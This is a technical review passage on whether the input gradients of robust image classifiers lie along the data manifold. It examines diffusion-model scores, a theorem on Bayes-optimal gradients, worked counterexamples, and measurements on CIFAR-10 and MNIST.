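The proof therefore does not require the scores to be tangent to the manifold. It still holds when they have large off-manifold components, as long as those components are the same for every class.

### Class scores are mostly normal to the manifold

The scores do have a large off-manifold part. Bordt and colleagues examined the question in an appendix a year before Theorem 2 appeared. They write the density of class $i$ near the manifold as

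$$p(x \mid y=i) = h(\|x - x_M\|)\; p_M(x_M \mid y=i)$$

where $x_M$ is the point of the manifold nearest to $x$ and $h$ describes how the density changes with distance. If the data fill a band around the manifold evenly, $h$ is constant inside the band. Moving straight away from the manifold then leaves the density unchanged, and the score is tangent.

Bordt and colleagues concede that an even band may be unrealistic, so they also try a Gaussian decay. With standard deviation $\sigma$, the log density contains the term $-\|x-x_M\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, whose gradient is

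$$\frac{x_M - x}{\sigma^2}$$

This vector points back to the manifold. It is zero only if $x$ lies on the manifold, and noisy images almost never do. With $k = 128$, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is about $54\sigma$ from the manifold, so the normal part of its score has length about $54/\sigma$. The tangent part stays bounded as the noise shrinks.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved this without assuming a product form for the density. At any fixed point off the manifold but close enough to it, the angle between the score and the direction to the nearest manifold point goes to zero as the noise goes to zero, and so does the ratio of the score's tangent part to its normal part. To estimate the manifold's dimension $k$, they add a little noise to an image many times, compute a diffusion model's score at each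 noisy copy, and count the directions in which the scores have almost no length, which are the tangent directions. On spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the method returned 11 and 51. On a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it returned 1, whereas a standard linear method returned 98. If learned scores were tangent to the manifold, the method would have counted the wrong directions.

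*Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise* (2026) also describes the score near the manifold as essentially a normal vector field. The claim that class scores are tangent by definition is therefore wrong for the noise-perturbed distribution, which Srinivas and colleagues introduced to make the classifier well defined.

For points exactly on the manifold, the claim is nearly right. Liu, Zhang and Li (2025) show in *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data* that at low noise the score at these points is the tangent gradient of the log density plus a bounded term from the manifold's curvature. On a circle of radius $r$ with evenly spread data, the curvature term has length $1/(2r)$ and points to the centre, because the neighbouring data all lie on the inner side of the tangent line. Clean photographs may be close enough to the manifold for this result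 to apply, which gives some support to using the score as a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient. Srinivas and colleagues justify this substitution by saying that both lie on the same data manifold.

### A shared manifold makes the normal parts cancel

Bordt and colleagues noticed that the normal term depends only on the distance to the manifold, so it is the same for every class. They proposed replacing $\log p(x \mid y=i)$ with $\log\,[\,p(x \mid y=i)/p(x)\,]$, whose gradient is again tangent to the manifold. By Bayes' rule, this equals $\log p(y=i \mid x)$ up to a constant, so the Bayes-optimal classifier already includes the correction.

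Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, give the general version. For data with a positive density everywhere on a manifold, and for $x$ close to it, the log density of the noisy data is

$$\log p_\sigma(x) = -\frac{\|x - x_M\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log p_M(x_M) + H(x) + \text{const} + o(1)$$

Here $H$ depends on the manifold's curvature, the constant depends on the noise and the dimensions, and $o(1)$ vanishes as the noise goes to zero. If two classes share the manifold, subtracting one log density from the other leaves only the difference between their $\log p_M(x_M)$ terms. That difference stays the same when $x$ moves straight off the manifold, because $x_M$ does not change. For points on the manifold, the theorem of Liu and colleagues gives the corresponding result for gradients, that the difference between two class scores is tangent to the manifold up to an error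 of order $\sigma$.

So the conclusion about tangent gradients still holds at low noise if all the classes share one manifold. However, the class information is in the density term, and Li and colleagues stress that the distance term, which cancels, is larger by a factor of order $1/\sigma^2$, or 100 at $\sigma = 0.1$. Subtracting the learned scores of two classes at low noise would therefore probably not give the Bayes-optimal gradient reliably, because a small relative error in either score would be larger than the difference between them.

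### When the classes lie on different surfaces

To see what happens without a shared manifold, it helps to write the score in terms of denoising. Let $D_i(x)$ be the average of all clean images of class $i$ that could have produced the noisy image $x$, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula that diffusion models use for the score, $\psi_i(x) = (D_i(x) - x)/\sigma^2$, is then exact. The gradient of the log-odds between two classes is therefore

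$$\psi_i(x) - \psi_j(x) = \frac{D_i(x) - D_j(x)}{\sigma^2}$$

and the noisy image $x$ has dropped out. For cats and dogs, the gradient is the best reconstruction of $x$ as a cat minus the best reconstruction of $x$ as a dog, at any level of noise.

At low noise, the reconstruction is the nearest point on the class's manifold, up to an error of order $\sigma^2$, as *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows for a single manifold. If cats and dogs both surround $x$ on one surface, the two reconstructions nearly coincide, and the tiny difference between them runs along the surface. Otherwise, the reconstructions are images some distance apart, and the straight line between them need not run along either class's manifold.

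A made-up example in the plane shows how badly this can turn out. Let the images of class A lie on the line $x_2 = 0$ and those of class B on the line $x_2 = a$, with the same distribution of $x_1$ in both. Noise turns each line into a band of standard deviation $\sigma$. The $x_1$ terms cancel, and the log-odds of B against A are

$$\frac{x_2^2 - (x_2 - a)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2a\,x_2 - a^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

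The gradient is $(0,\ a/\sigma^2)$. Both lines run in the direction $(1, 0)$, so the gradient is normal to both. Its tangent fraction is 0 and its $\rho$ is 1, the worst possible value. The log-odds are linear, so this holds for noise of any length. Reducing $\sigma$ makes the gradient longer but doesn't change its direction.

This classifier is Bayes-optimal. It responds to $x_2$ because only $x_2$ distinguishes the classes, and it ignores the distractor $x_1$, as Theorem 2 implies. But the signal takes only the values 0 and $a$, so it doesn't vary within either class, and there is no direction of variation to which a gradient could be tangent.

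Real image classes may well resemble the two lines. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) tested common image datasets and concluded that they lie on a disjoint union of manifolds of differing dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) summarizes the result as images of the same class sharing one support and images of different classes having disconnected supports. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports diffusion-based estimates of 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Such estimates vary a lot with the method, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But if the dimensions differ at all, the digits do not share one manifold in the sense that the cancellation requires.

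### Defining the manifold for all classes jointly

One could defend Theorem 2 by taking the relevant manifold to contain all the classes at once, including the directions between them. Srinivas and colleagues do this in practice by fitting one autoencoder with $k = 128$ to all of CIFAR-10. The defense works in the two-line example if we add a third pixel that is always zero. Both lines and the log-odds gradient then lie in the plane $x_3 = 0$, and the classifier can still ignore the off-manifold direction $x_3$.

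It works for any number of classes if each lies on a flat surface. All the reconstructions $D_j(x)$, and the differences between them, then lie in the smallest flat surface that contains every class. The dimension of this joint surface depends on how the class surfaces are arranged. For ten parallel surfaces of dimension 128, it has at most nine more dimensions than each class surface. For ten surfaces in general position, it has $10 \times 128 + 9 = 1{,}289$ of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. A random vector would then have a tangent fraction of 0.65, so a tangent gradient would be much less impressive.

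Even a joint manifold as simple as the plane in the example changes what "tangent" means. Most of the plane lies between or beyond the two lines, where there are no images of either class. Moving along such a manifold therefore no longer keeps an image realistic, even though this property was what made the manifold account appealing.

Curvature can also make the gradient normal to the manifold, even when both classes lie on it. In another made-up example, the joint manifold is a circle of radius $r$, with class A on a short arc around $(r, 0)$ and class B on a short arc around $(-r, 0)$. At $(r, 0)$, the best reconstruction as A is close to $(r, 0)$, and the best reconstruction as B is close to $(-r, 0)$. The gradient of the log-odds of A against B is then about $(2r/\sigma^2,\ 0)$, which points along the diameter, at right angles to the circle.

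A joint manifold therefore guarantees tangent gradients only if it is roughly flat between the classes, or if both classes occur very close to $x$. The second condition probably fails for typical images at low noise, since most photographs of cats have no photographs of dogs very close to them. Adding noise does not help much. Under very heavy noise each $D_j(x)$ approaches the average image of its class, so the log-odds gradient has the same direction everywhere and cannot stay tangent to a curved manifold.

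### Classes that differ only in low-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, base a theory of adversarial examples on a setting similar to the two-line case. They call high-variance features on-manifold and low-variance features off-manifold. In their example of telling birds from insects, wing length is an on-manifold feature. It varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak is an off-manifold feature that hardly varies within either class, and it distinguishes the cases that wing length can't. If the classes overlap on the manifold, the optimal classifier has to use off-manifold features.

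Haldar and colleagues prove, for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network, that gradient descent learns the off-manifold weights slowly. The number of steps grows with the squared ratio of the on-manifold to the off-manifold standard deviation, so a ratio of 10 means about 100 times as many steps. The training loss can be close to zero before these weights are learned. In that case, ordinary training stops at a boundary that classifies the data correctly but passes so close to them that an attack needs only a small perturbation to move an input across it.

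Srinivas and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation. Haldar and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are fragile because they have learned too little from the off-manifold features, while Srinivas and colleagues argue that they respond too strongly to off-manifold changes. The conflict is partly about what "off-manifold" means. A beak is informative, so a manifold defined for both classes jointly would include the direction from "no beak" to "beak", and Srinivas and colleagues would not want a classifier to ignore it. The two groups also disagree about what makes ordinary networks fragile, though both could be right about different directions.

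The evidence from Haldar and colleagues is suggestive at best. They trained networks on clean images for far longer than usual, and the networks became more robust, as the theory predicts. With an optimizer that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss, a network reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues found for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 60% under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 47% for an adversarially trained network in earlier work. These results may overstate robustness, because the attack, projected gradient descent, follows the gradient of the loss. That gradient can nearly vanish after hundreds of epochs at near-zero loss, so the attack may have missed adversarial examples. The gains also disappeared in networks with batch normalization, a standard component of modern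 image classifiers.

Another problem is that the data model treats the on-manifold features as independent within each class. If two classes overlap over 90% of their range in each of 128 such features, their overall overlap is $0.9^{128}$, or about one in a million. The classes are then practically separable on the manifold, and the optimal classifier hardly needs the beak. Features of real images are not independent, so the overlap could be much larger, but the experiments do not measure it.

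### The distractor need not cancel

The last step of the proof has a separate gap, which exists even when the data fill the whole space. Definition 3 requires only that the distractor *by itself* be independent of the label. But the proof needs the distractor part of the score to be the same for every class, and that score depends on the whole image.

Consider an invented image with two pixels. The background pixel $b$ has a standard normal distribution. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of $b$. The other pixel is $s = yb$ plus normal noise of variance $\nu^2$. Looking at $b$ alone reveals nothing about $y$, so Definition 3 accepts $b$ as a distractor. The log-odds of $+1$ against $-1$ are

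$$\frac{(s+b)^2 - (s-b)^2}{2\nu^2} = \frac{2sb}{\nu^2}$$

and their derivative with respect to $b$ is $2s/\nu^2$, which is zero only if $s = 0$. The Bayes-optimal classifier checks whether the two pixels have the same sign, and for that it has to look at both.

In this example, $s$ alone is also independent of the label, because $yb$ has the same normal distribution for either value of $y$. Dropping $s$ and keeping $b$ would be as sparse as dropping $b$ and keeping $s$, so Definition 3 does not determine which pixel is the signal.

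One might object that multiplying a pixel by the label is contrived. A small change makes the example more natural and leaves only one sparsest mask. Suppose the task is to tell light animals ($y = +1$) from dark ones ($y = -1$) in unknown lighting. The background pixel $b$ shows the brightness of the light, and the animal's pixel is $s = y + b$ plus noise of variance $\nu^2$. The background is still independent of the label, while the animal's pixel is not, so $s$ is the signal and $b$ the distractor. The log-odds are now

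$$\frac{(s - b + 1)^2 - (s - b - 1)^2}{2\nu^2} = \frac{2(s-b)}{\nu^2}$$

with gradient $(2/\nu^2,\ -2/\nu^2)$. The best possible classifier subtracts the lighting, and it is exactly as sensitive to the distractor as to the signal. Srinivas and colleagues explain Theorem 2 by saying that the optimal classifier needs only the signal, and here that is false.

The proof works if signal and distractor are independent within each class. The class density is then $p(s \mid y)\,p(b)$, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $b$ does not involve $y$, so the distractor part cancels. A somewhat weaker condition is enough, namely that the distractor gives no further information about the label once the signal is known. Srinivas and colleagues meet this condition in the digit images to which they add a letter as a distractor. The letter is always an "A" and is always in the half of the image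 without the digit, so it adds no information once the digit is known.

Photographs are less likely to meet this condition. A background can be independent of the class and still show how bright the light is or how far away the animal is. The same patch of tawny fur could belong to a nearby cat or a distant lion, and the size of the trees behind it helps distinguish the two.

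## Why robust training would reduce off-manifold sensitivity first

A robustly trained network need not ignore off-manifold changes, even if the Bayes-optimal classifier does. A gradient-norm penalty is the same for the gradients $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$, whatever the direction of the manifold's tangent line. Srinivas and colleagues call such objectives isotropic. They describe the claim that robust models are nonetheless off-manifold robust as perhaps surprising, and they offer two arguments for it.

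### Argument 1: only on-manifold flattening raises the classification loss

The tangent part $g_{\text{on}}$ and the off-manifold part $g_{\text{off}}$ of the gradient are orthogonal, so the gradient-norm objective splits:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|^2\,\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$$

The classification loss depends only on the outputs at training images, which lie on the manifold. Reducing $g_{\text{on}}$ makes the output vary less from one image to the next, which eventually makes the classes harder to separate. Reducing $g_{\text{off}}$ does not have this effect, so training would reduce it first even though the penalty is isotropic.

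A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Let the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane with $x_1$ of mean 0 and variance 1, let the target be $y = x_1$, and let the model be $f(x) = a x_1 + b x_2$. With squared error, the objective is

$$(a-1)^2 + \lambda(a^2 + b^2)$$

and its minimum is at $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, $b = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the model keeps 99% of its on-manifold sensitivity and none of its off-manifold sensitivity. Only when $\lambda$ is around 1 does the on-manifold part fall to a half.

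This argument predicts that, at the exact minimum, any positive $\lambda$ removes the off-manifold gradient completely, but Srinivas and colleagues observe a gradual decline as they strengthen the regularization. Finite training could account for the difference. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $b$ by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ at each step. After 10,000 steps with $\eta = 0.01$, about 82% of the initial $b$ remains for $\lambda = 0.001$, 14% for $\lambda = 0.01$ and almost none for $\lambda = 0.1$. Another possible explanation is that the argument's assumptions hold only approximately.

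The argument assumes that off-manifold directions carry no information about the label, which is doubtful if the classes lie on different surfaces. It also assumes that training can change the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient independently. Srinivas and colleagues state this second assumption but do not test it separately. There is always a function that satisfies it. If every point near the manifold is given the value that $f$ has at the nearest manifold point, $g_{\text{off}}$ vanishes and the outputs on the data stay the same. But a given network may be unable to represent that function. An extreme example is the linear model $f(x) = x_1$ on a circle, whose gradient is $(1, 0)$ everywhere. This gradient is tangent to the circle at the top and bottom and normal to it at the far left and right. Averaged over the circle, half of its squared length is off the manifold. No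 linear model has a smaller off-manifold share, so a penalty can only shrink both parts together.

Deep networks are much more flexible than this, though it is hard to say how close they come to full independence. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that one could make Argument 1 rigorous by assuming a simple enough class of models.

They also note that the argument may not be exact, because it concerns the data manifold while their Theorem 2 places the optimal gradient on the signal manifold. This gap seems less serious. If a distractor adds no information once the signal is known, sensitivity to it only adds random variation to the output. The classification loss then already favours removing that sensitivity, as does the penalty.

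### Argument 2: linear models with weight decay

For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, the input gradient is $w$, so gradient-norm regularization is the same as weight decay, which penalizes $\|w\|_2^2$. Suppose all training images lie in a linear subspace, and write $w = w_{\text{on}} + w_{\text{off}}$, with $w_{\text{off}}$ orthogonal to the subspace. Then $w_{\text{off}}^\top x = 0$ for every training image. Removing $w_{\text{off}}$ lowers the penalty without changing any training predictions, so the best $w$ has no off-manifold part. Off-manifold perturbations then don't change the model's output. This holds for any loss that depends on $w$ only through the predictions.

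The same reasoning covers $\ell_2$ adversarial training. Let the labels be $y = \pm 1$ and the loss $L(y\,w^\top x)$, where $L$ is a decreasing function. The perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ that does the most damage is $\delta = -\varepsilon y\, w/\|w\|_2$. It lowers $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ for every image, so the training objective is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\; L\bigl(y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_2\bigr)$$

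As before, deleting $w_{\text{off}}$ leaves $w^\top x$ unchanged on the data and shortens $w$, which lowers the loss. Unlike the first-order argument for deep networks, this argument holds for any $\varepsilon$.

The argument fails for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and projecting $w$ onto the data subspace can increase that sum. For example, suppose the data lie along $t = (0.6, 0.8)$ and we require $w^\top t = 1$, which fixes the predictions. The tangent solution $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ has $\|w\|_1 = 1.4$, but the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $w = (0, 1.25)$, with $\|w\|_1 = 1.25$. Its off-manifold part, $w - t = (-0.6, 0.45)$, has length 0.75, so its tangent fraction is 0.8.

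In more dimensions the discrepancy can be far larger. If the data lie along a random direction in CIFAR-10's pixel space, the least-penalized $w$ is nonzero only at the pixel value where that direction has its largest entry. The tangent fraction equals this entry, typically about 0.07. The example exaggerates, because photographs do not vary in random directions, but the difference between the two norms also appears in real networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) describes the CIFAR-10 gradients of $\ell_\infty$-trained networks as very sparse but discontinuous, and those of $\ell_2$-trained networks as smooth but less sparse. Srinivas and colleagues trained their adversarial models with $\ell_2$ perturbations, the case in which the linear argument works.

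The extension of Argument 2 to distractors relies on the claim that a least-squares model gives zero weight to any input coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label. This is false when coordinates are correlated with each other. In the example of light and dark animals in unknown lighting, the background pixel $b$ is uncorrelated with the label, but least squares gives it a weight of $-1/(1+\nu^2)$ and gives the animal's pixel a weight of $1/(1+\nu^2)$.

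### Where the off-manifold sensitivity comes from

Both arguments assume that an ordinary network *has* off-manifold sensitivity that it does not need. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for a simple case and identify the source. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(w_i^\top x,\, 0)$$

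Training changes only the vectors $w_i$, whose entries start out random with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The data lie in a $k$-dimensional linear subspace. The derivative of $w_i^\top x$ with respect to $w_i$ is $x$, so each training step adds a combination of training images to $w_i$ and changes it only within this subspace. The part of $w_i$ orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training.

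These leftover weights give the trained network a large off-manifold gradient. If a fraction $p$ of the hidden neurons is active at an image, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-(d-k)/16}$

$$\|g_{\text{off}}\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{p\,(d-k)}{2d}}$$

An upper bound twice as large as the lower bound holds with the same probability. If we treat CIFAR-10's manifold as a flat subspace, with $k = 128$ and half the neurons active, the off-manifold gradient has a length between 0.49 and 0.98. If the network's output at an image is 5, then to first order a step of length 5 to 10 perpendicular to the subspace brings the output to zero. This step is fairly small compared with the length of an image with pixel values of around 1, which is about 55.

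Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single off-manifold direction can change the predicted label of every point in the subspace, though the step size needed depends on the point. The proof requires the number of off-manifold directions, $d - k$, to be much larger than the number of hidden neurons, $m$, with $d - k \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. At CIFAR-10's dimensions, this condition allows at most eight hidden neurons. They call it a technical limitation of the proof.

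If leftover initial weights cause the off-manifold sensitivity, removing them should not worsen the classifier's performance on the data, as Argument 1 predicts. Dividing the initial weights by 10 divides the bounds on $\|g_{\text{off}}\|$ by 10. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the upper bound by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps of size $\eta$, because only the penalty changes the orthogonal weights. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, on random points from a sphere and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. As they reduced the initial weights of the first layer, attacks restricted to the off-manifold directions needed larger perturbations to succeed, while attacks within the data subspace needed perturbations of about the same size as before. This result is the most direct support for the premise that one kind of sensitivity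 can change without the other, although it covers only flat data manifolds.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover initial weights are not the main cause. With the logistic loss, once a network classifies all its training data correctly, its weights keep growing and, under some regularity conditions, converge in direction to a maximum-margin solution, which is a combination of training images. The initial weights therefore become a negligible share of the total if training continues long enough. They concede that real training is finite and that the effect of the initial weights can matter in practice.

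In Haldar and colleagues' own model, the data form clusters, each with its own label. A low-dimensional signal varies within each cluster, and a random vector spread over all of pixel space displaces the whole cluster. These displacements lie largely outside the signal's subspace, and the maximum-margin network learns weights along them. Haldar and colleagues prove that such a network classifies typical new points correctly with high probability, but that small off-manifold perturbations can change its answers. As the gap between the dimension of pixel space and that of the signal grows, their bound on the $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to change an answer falls towards a constant, and their bound on the largest change needed to any single pixel falls to zero. In simulations, small initial weights or weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust, and the off-manifold vulnerability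 remained similar.

The two results affect Argument 1 differently. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, a cluster's displacement identifies its label, so the "off-manifold" weights help the classifier, and penalizing them conflicts with minimizing the classification loss.

Their experiments on real images do not show which of the two explanations is correct. Adding a grey border to MNIST digits, which adds pixels without changing the distances between images, made convolutional networks easier to attack. Raising the resolution of photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels a side had the same effect, while the estimated dimension of the data stayed at about 30. But a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it would probably respond to changes in an empty border wherever its weights came from.

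Some evidence suggests that ordinary training adds off-manifold sensitivity beyond what leftover weights contribute. Bordt and colleagues tracked the tangent fraction during training on generated digits. It started at the random baseline, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Leftover weights stay constant, so they can explain why the fraction starts low but don't easily explain why it falls later.

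Haldar and colleagues also sketch an informal account of adversarial training, in which the perturbed images fill a ball around each training image. Together these balls have the full dimension of pixel space, so the dimension gap disappears. This explains how a network gets any feedback about off-manifold directions, but not why it should lose more sensitivity in those directions than along the manifold, since the balls extend equally far in both.

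### Tilted boundaries and low-variance directions

Kim and colleagues suggested an answer four years before Srinivas and colleagues, building on Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting perspective. In this view, an ordinary classifier's decision boundary separates the classes but is tilted along directions in which the data vary little. The boundary then passes close to the data, and the shortest way across it leads off the manifold. Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it would point along the manifold towards the other class.

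Kim and colleagues tested this on two classes of 3,000 points each, drawn from narrow Gaussian distributions in the plane. A small ReLU network trained normally reached 100% test accuracy, but its decision boundary was tilted, and attacks moved points away from the data. They then trained networks against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.25 and 0.5. The boundary tilted less, and least at size 0.5, and attacks moved points towards the other class. They present this as a sanity check and leave further justification to future work.

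For noise instead of attacks, the Gaussian case has an exact solution. If two classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, the log-odds of the Bayes-optimal classifier have the gradient $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Adding Gaussian noise to the data changes this to

$$(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Delta$$

When the data vary along a direction with variance $v$, independently of the other directions, the noise therefore multiplies the classifier's sensitivity along that direction by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$. The sensitivity barely changes if $v$ is much larger than $\sigma^2$ and nearly vanishes if $v$ is much smaller. Weight decay in linear regression produces the same factor with $\lambda$ in place of $\sigma^2$.

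Suppose each class has standard deviation 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and the means differ by $(2, 0.1)$. If we treat the horizontal direction as the manifold, the best classifier for each noise level is as follows:

| Training noise $\sigma$ | Gradient | Tangent fraction | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 10) | 0.20 | 87% |
| 0.3 | (1.83, 1.00) | 0.88 | 85% |
| 1 | (1.00, 0.10) | 0.995 | 84% |

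Here the vertical direction carries information about the label, but the noise still removes the classifier's sensitivity to it. Argument 1 therefore explains why sensitivity to off-manifold directions falls first without assuming that those directions are uninformative. The data only need to vary little along them, because small perturbations then overwhelm any information they contain. The directions would have to be uninformative only for the sensitivity to fall without any loss of accuracy.

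This version also suits real data, which have some variance in every direction. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 principal components, the directions of greatest variance, account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. The first 98 components therefore average about 0.92% of the total variance each, the next 118 about 0.042%, and the remaining 2,856 about 0.0018%. In a linear model with weight decay, a penalty that halves the sensitivity along a typical direction in the middle group removes about 96% of the sensitivity along a typical direction in the last group and about 4% along one in the first. The variance declines steadily, so no sharp line separates the directions where the model loses sensitivity from those where it keeps it.

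### The span of the data is not the tangent space

However, principal components describe the whole dataset, while tangent directions differ from image to image. The linear arguments place the gradient in the span of the training data, the set of all weighted sums of training images. This span is the tangent space if the manifold is flat and passes through the origin, but it can be much larger if the manifold is curved.

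Bordt and colleagues built their counterexample on this difference. For every dimension $d > 1$, they construct a closed curve that they say lies in no proper subspace of $\mathbb{R}^d$. It runs mostly along the edges of a cube, alternating between the first coordinate and the others, so half its length is parallel to the first axis and the rest is perpendicular. They smooth the corners to make the curve a manifold. The label is the sign of $x_1$, and a short stretch of the curve around $x_1 = 0$ contains no data, leaving a gap between the classes.

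They then prove that a maximum-margin two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width depends only on $x_1$. It makes no errors, and its gradient points along the first axis at every data point. This gradient is tangent to the curve for more than 49% of the data and normal to it for more than 49%. Bordt and colleagues use known results on how very wide networks train to argue that ordinary training can produce such a classifier.

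Argument 2 does not apply here, because the curve spans the whole space, so every vector lies in the span of the data. Adversarial training with small perturbations would not change the predictions either, since the boundary $x_1 = 0$ is already as far from both classes as possible. Under Argument 1, however, a sufficiently flexible network with a gradient penalty could make its output constant near the stretches of the curve perpendicular to the first axis, because the label is constant on them. The normal gradient would then disappear there. This depends on the network being able to change its gradient in one place without disturbing its outputs elsewhere.

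CIFAR-10 resembles the curve more than the flat subspace. Its 60,000 images almost certainly span all 3,072 dimensions, so the exact version of Argument 2 implies nothing about it, and only the version based on variance applies. But confining the gradient to the high-variance directions would not by itself make it tangent to the manifold. Haldar and colleagues estimate the local dimension of CIFAR-10 at 9, 28 or 32, depending on the method, while the whole dataset needs 216 components for 95% of its variance. Suppose a 30-dimensional tangent space lies within the space of those 216 components. A gradient pointing in a random direction in the larger space would have a tangent fraction of about $\sqrt{30/216} = 0.37$. This is well above the 0.10 expected for a random direction in pixel space, but only 14% of the gradient's squared length would be tangent.

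A local version of Argument 2 would close the gap. A ReLU network divides pixel space into regions, and within each region it is exactly $f(x) = Jx + b$. Suppose many training images lie in one region. Any part of $J$ that is orthogonal to all the *differences* between these images adds the same amount to the output at each of them. The offset $b$ could supply that amount instead, so a penalty on $J$ would remove this part without changing the outputs on these images. The rest of $J$ lies in the span of the differences, which are nearly tangent to the manifold if it is smooth and the images are close together. But this argument requires that the network can adjust each region separately and that the regions contain many images.

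Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study the opposite case, in which the data are so sparse that a model can fit each training image independently. With one image $x_i$ per region and no limit on the offset $b$, the smallest $J$ that fits the image would be zero. They therefore limit the offset too, requiring $\|J\|^2 + \|b\|^2 \le \alpha$ at every training image. They prove that the lowest training loss then requires every row of $J$ to be a multiple of $x_i$. The intuition is Argument 2 applied to the span of a single image. A row of fixed length changes the output $Jx_i$ most when it is parallel to $x_i$, so any component orthogonal to $x_i$ uses up part of $\alpha$ without changing the output.

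They call such a model "normal-aligned", where "normal" refers to the normals of the hyperplanes that separate a network's regions, not to directions normal to the data manifold. They also prove that a normal-aligned model is as locally robust as possible among linear approximations that classify $x_i$ correctly and satisfy a condition that excludes constant functions. Like Melamed and colleagues, they point out that the ordinary loss leaves the unwanted components in place. A penalty on the output's response to small noise, such as the smoothness penalty, removes these components.

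This can make gradients legible without any manifold, because the gradient map of a normal-aligned classifier is a copy of the input image. But it can't be the full explanation for robust image classifiers. Under the cross-entropy loss, the optimal row for the correct class is a positive multiple of $x_i$, and the rows for all the other classes are the same negative multiple of it. Following the gradient from a photograph of a cat towards either "dog" or "ship" would therefore fade the cat in the same way. When Santurkar and colleagues used robust classifiers for image synthesis, following the gradient instead added features of the chosen class. Walker and colleagues also find that normal alignment on MNIST decreases with more data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Robust classifiers of photographs probably lie between the two cases, because there are too few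 images per region for the local argument to apply, but the images share too much structure for each to be fitted on its own.

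## How close to the tangent space robust gradients are in measurements

None of these arguments predicts how much of a real network's gradient remains off the manifold after robust training. The first relevant measurements were of how far adversarial examples lie from the manifold.

### Distance of adversarial examples from the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied ordinary convolutional networks on two datasets of characters. They made the first by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. For the second, the handwritten characters of EMNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. They then attacked the networks with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.3 and measured the distance from each adversarial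 example to its projection onto the manifold. On both datasets this distance was almost the full length of the perturbation. They conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost orthogonally.

An "almost orthogonal" perturbation can still have a clear relation to the manifold, so this result is only limited evidence about gradients. A perturbation with tangent fraction $t$ ends at a distance of $\sqrt{1-t^2}$ times its own length from a flat manifold. EMNIST images have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation has a tangent fraction of about $\sqrt{50/784} = 0.25$ and ends at a distance of 97% of its length. A perturbation with a tangent fraction of 0.4, well above the random baseline, still ends at a distance of 92% of its length.

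Kim and colleagues made a similar measurement on robust networks. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, some normally and some against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks of three strengths. On each dataset they also trained a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder that learns to make realistic reconstructions by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real images. Its codes had 10 numbers for the two simpler datasets and 128 for CIFAR-10. They took the distance of an image from the manifold to be the distance from its own reconstruction:

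$$d_\pi(x) = \|x - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x))\|_2$$

On all three datasets, adversarial examples for the robust networks were closer to the manifold than those for the ordinary networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them even closer. Kim and colleagues infer that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the image manifold.

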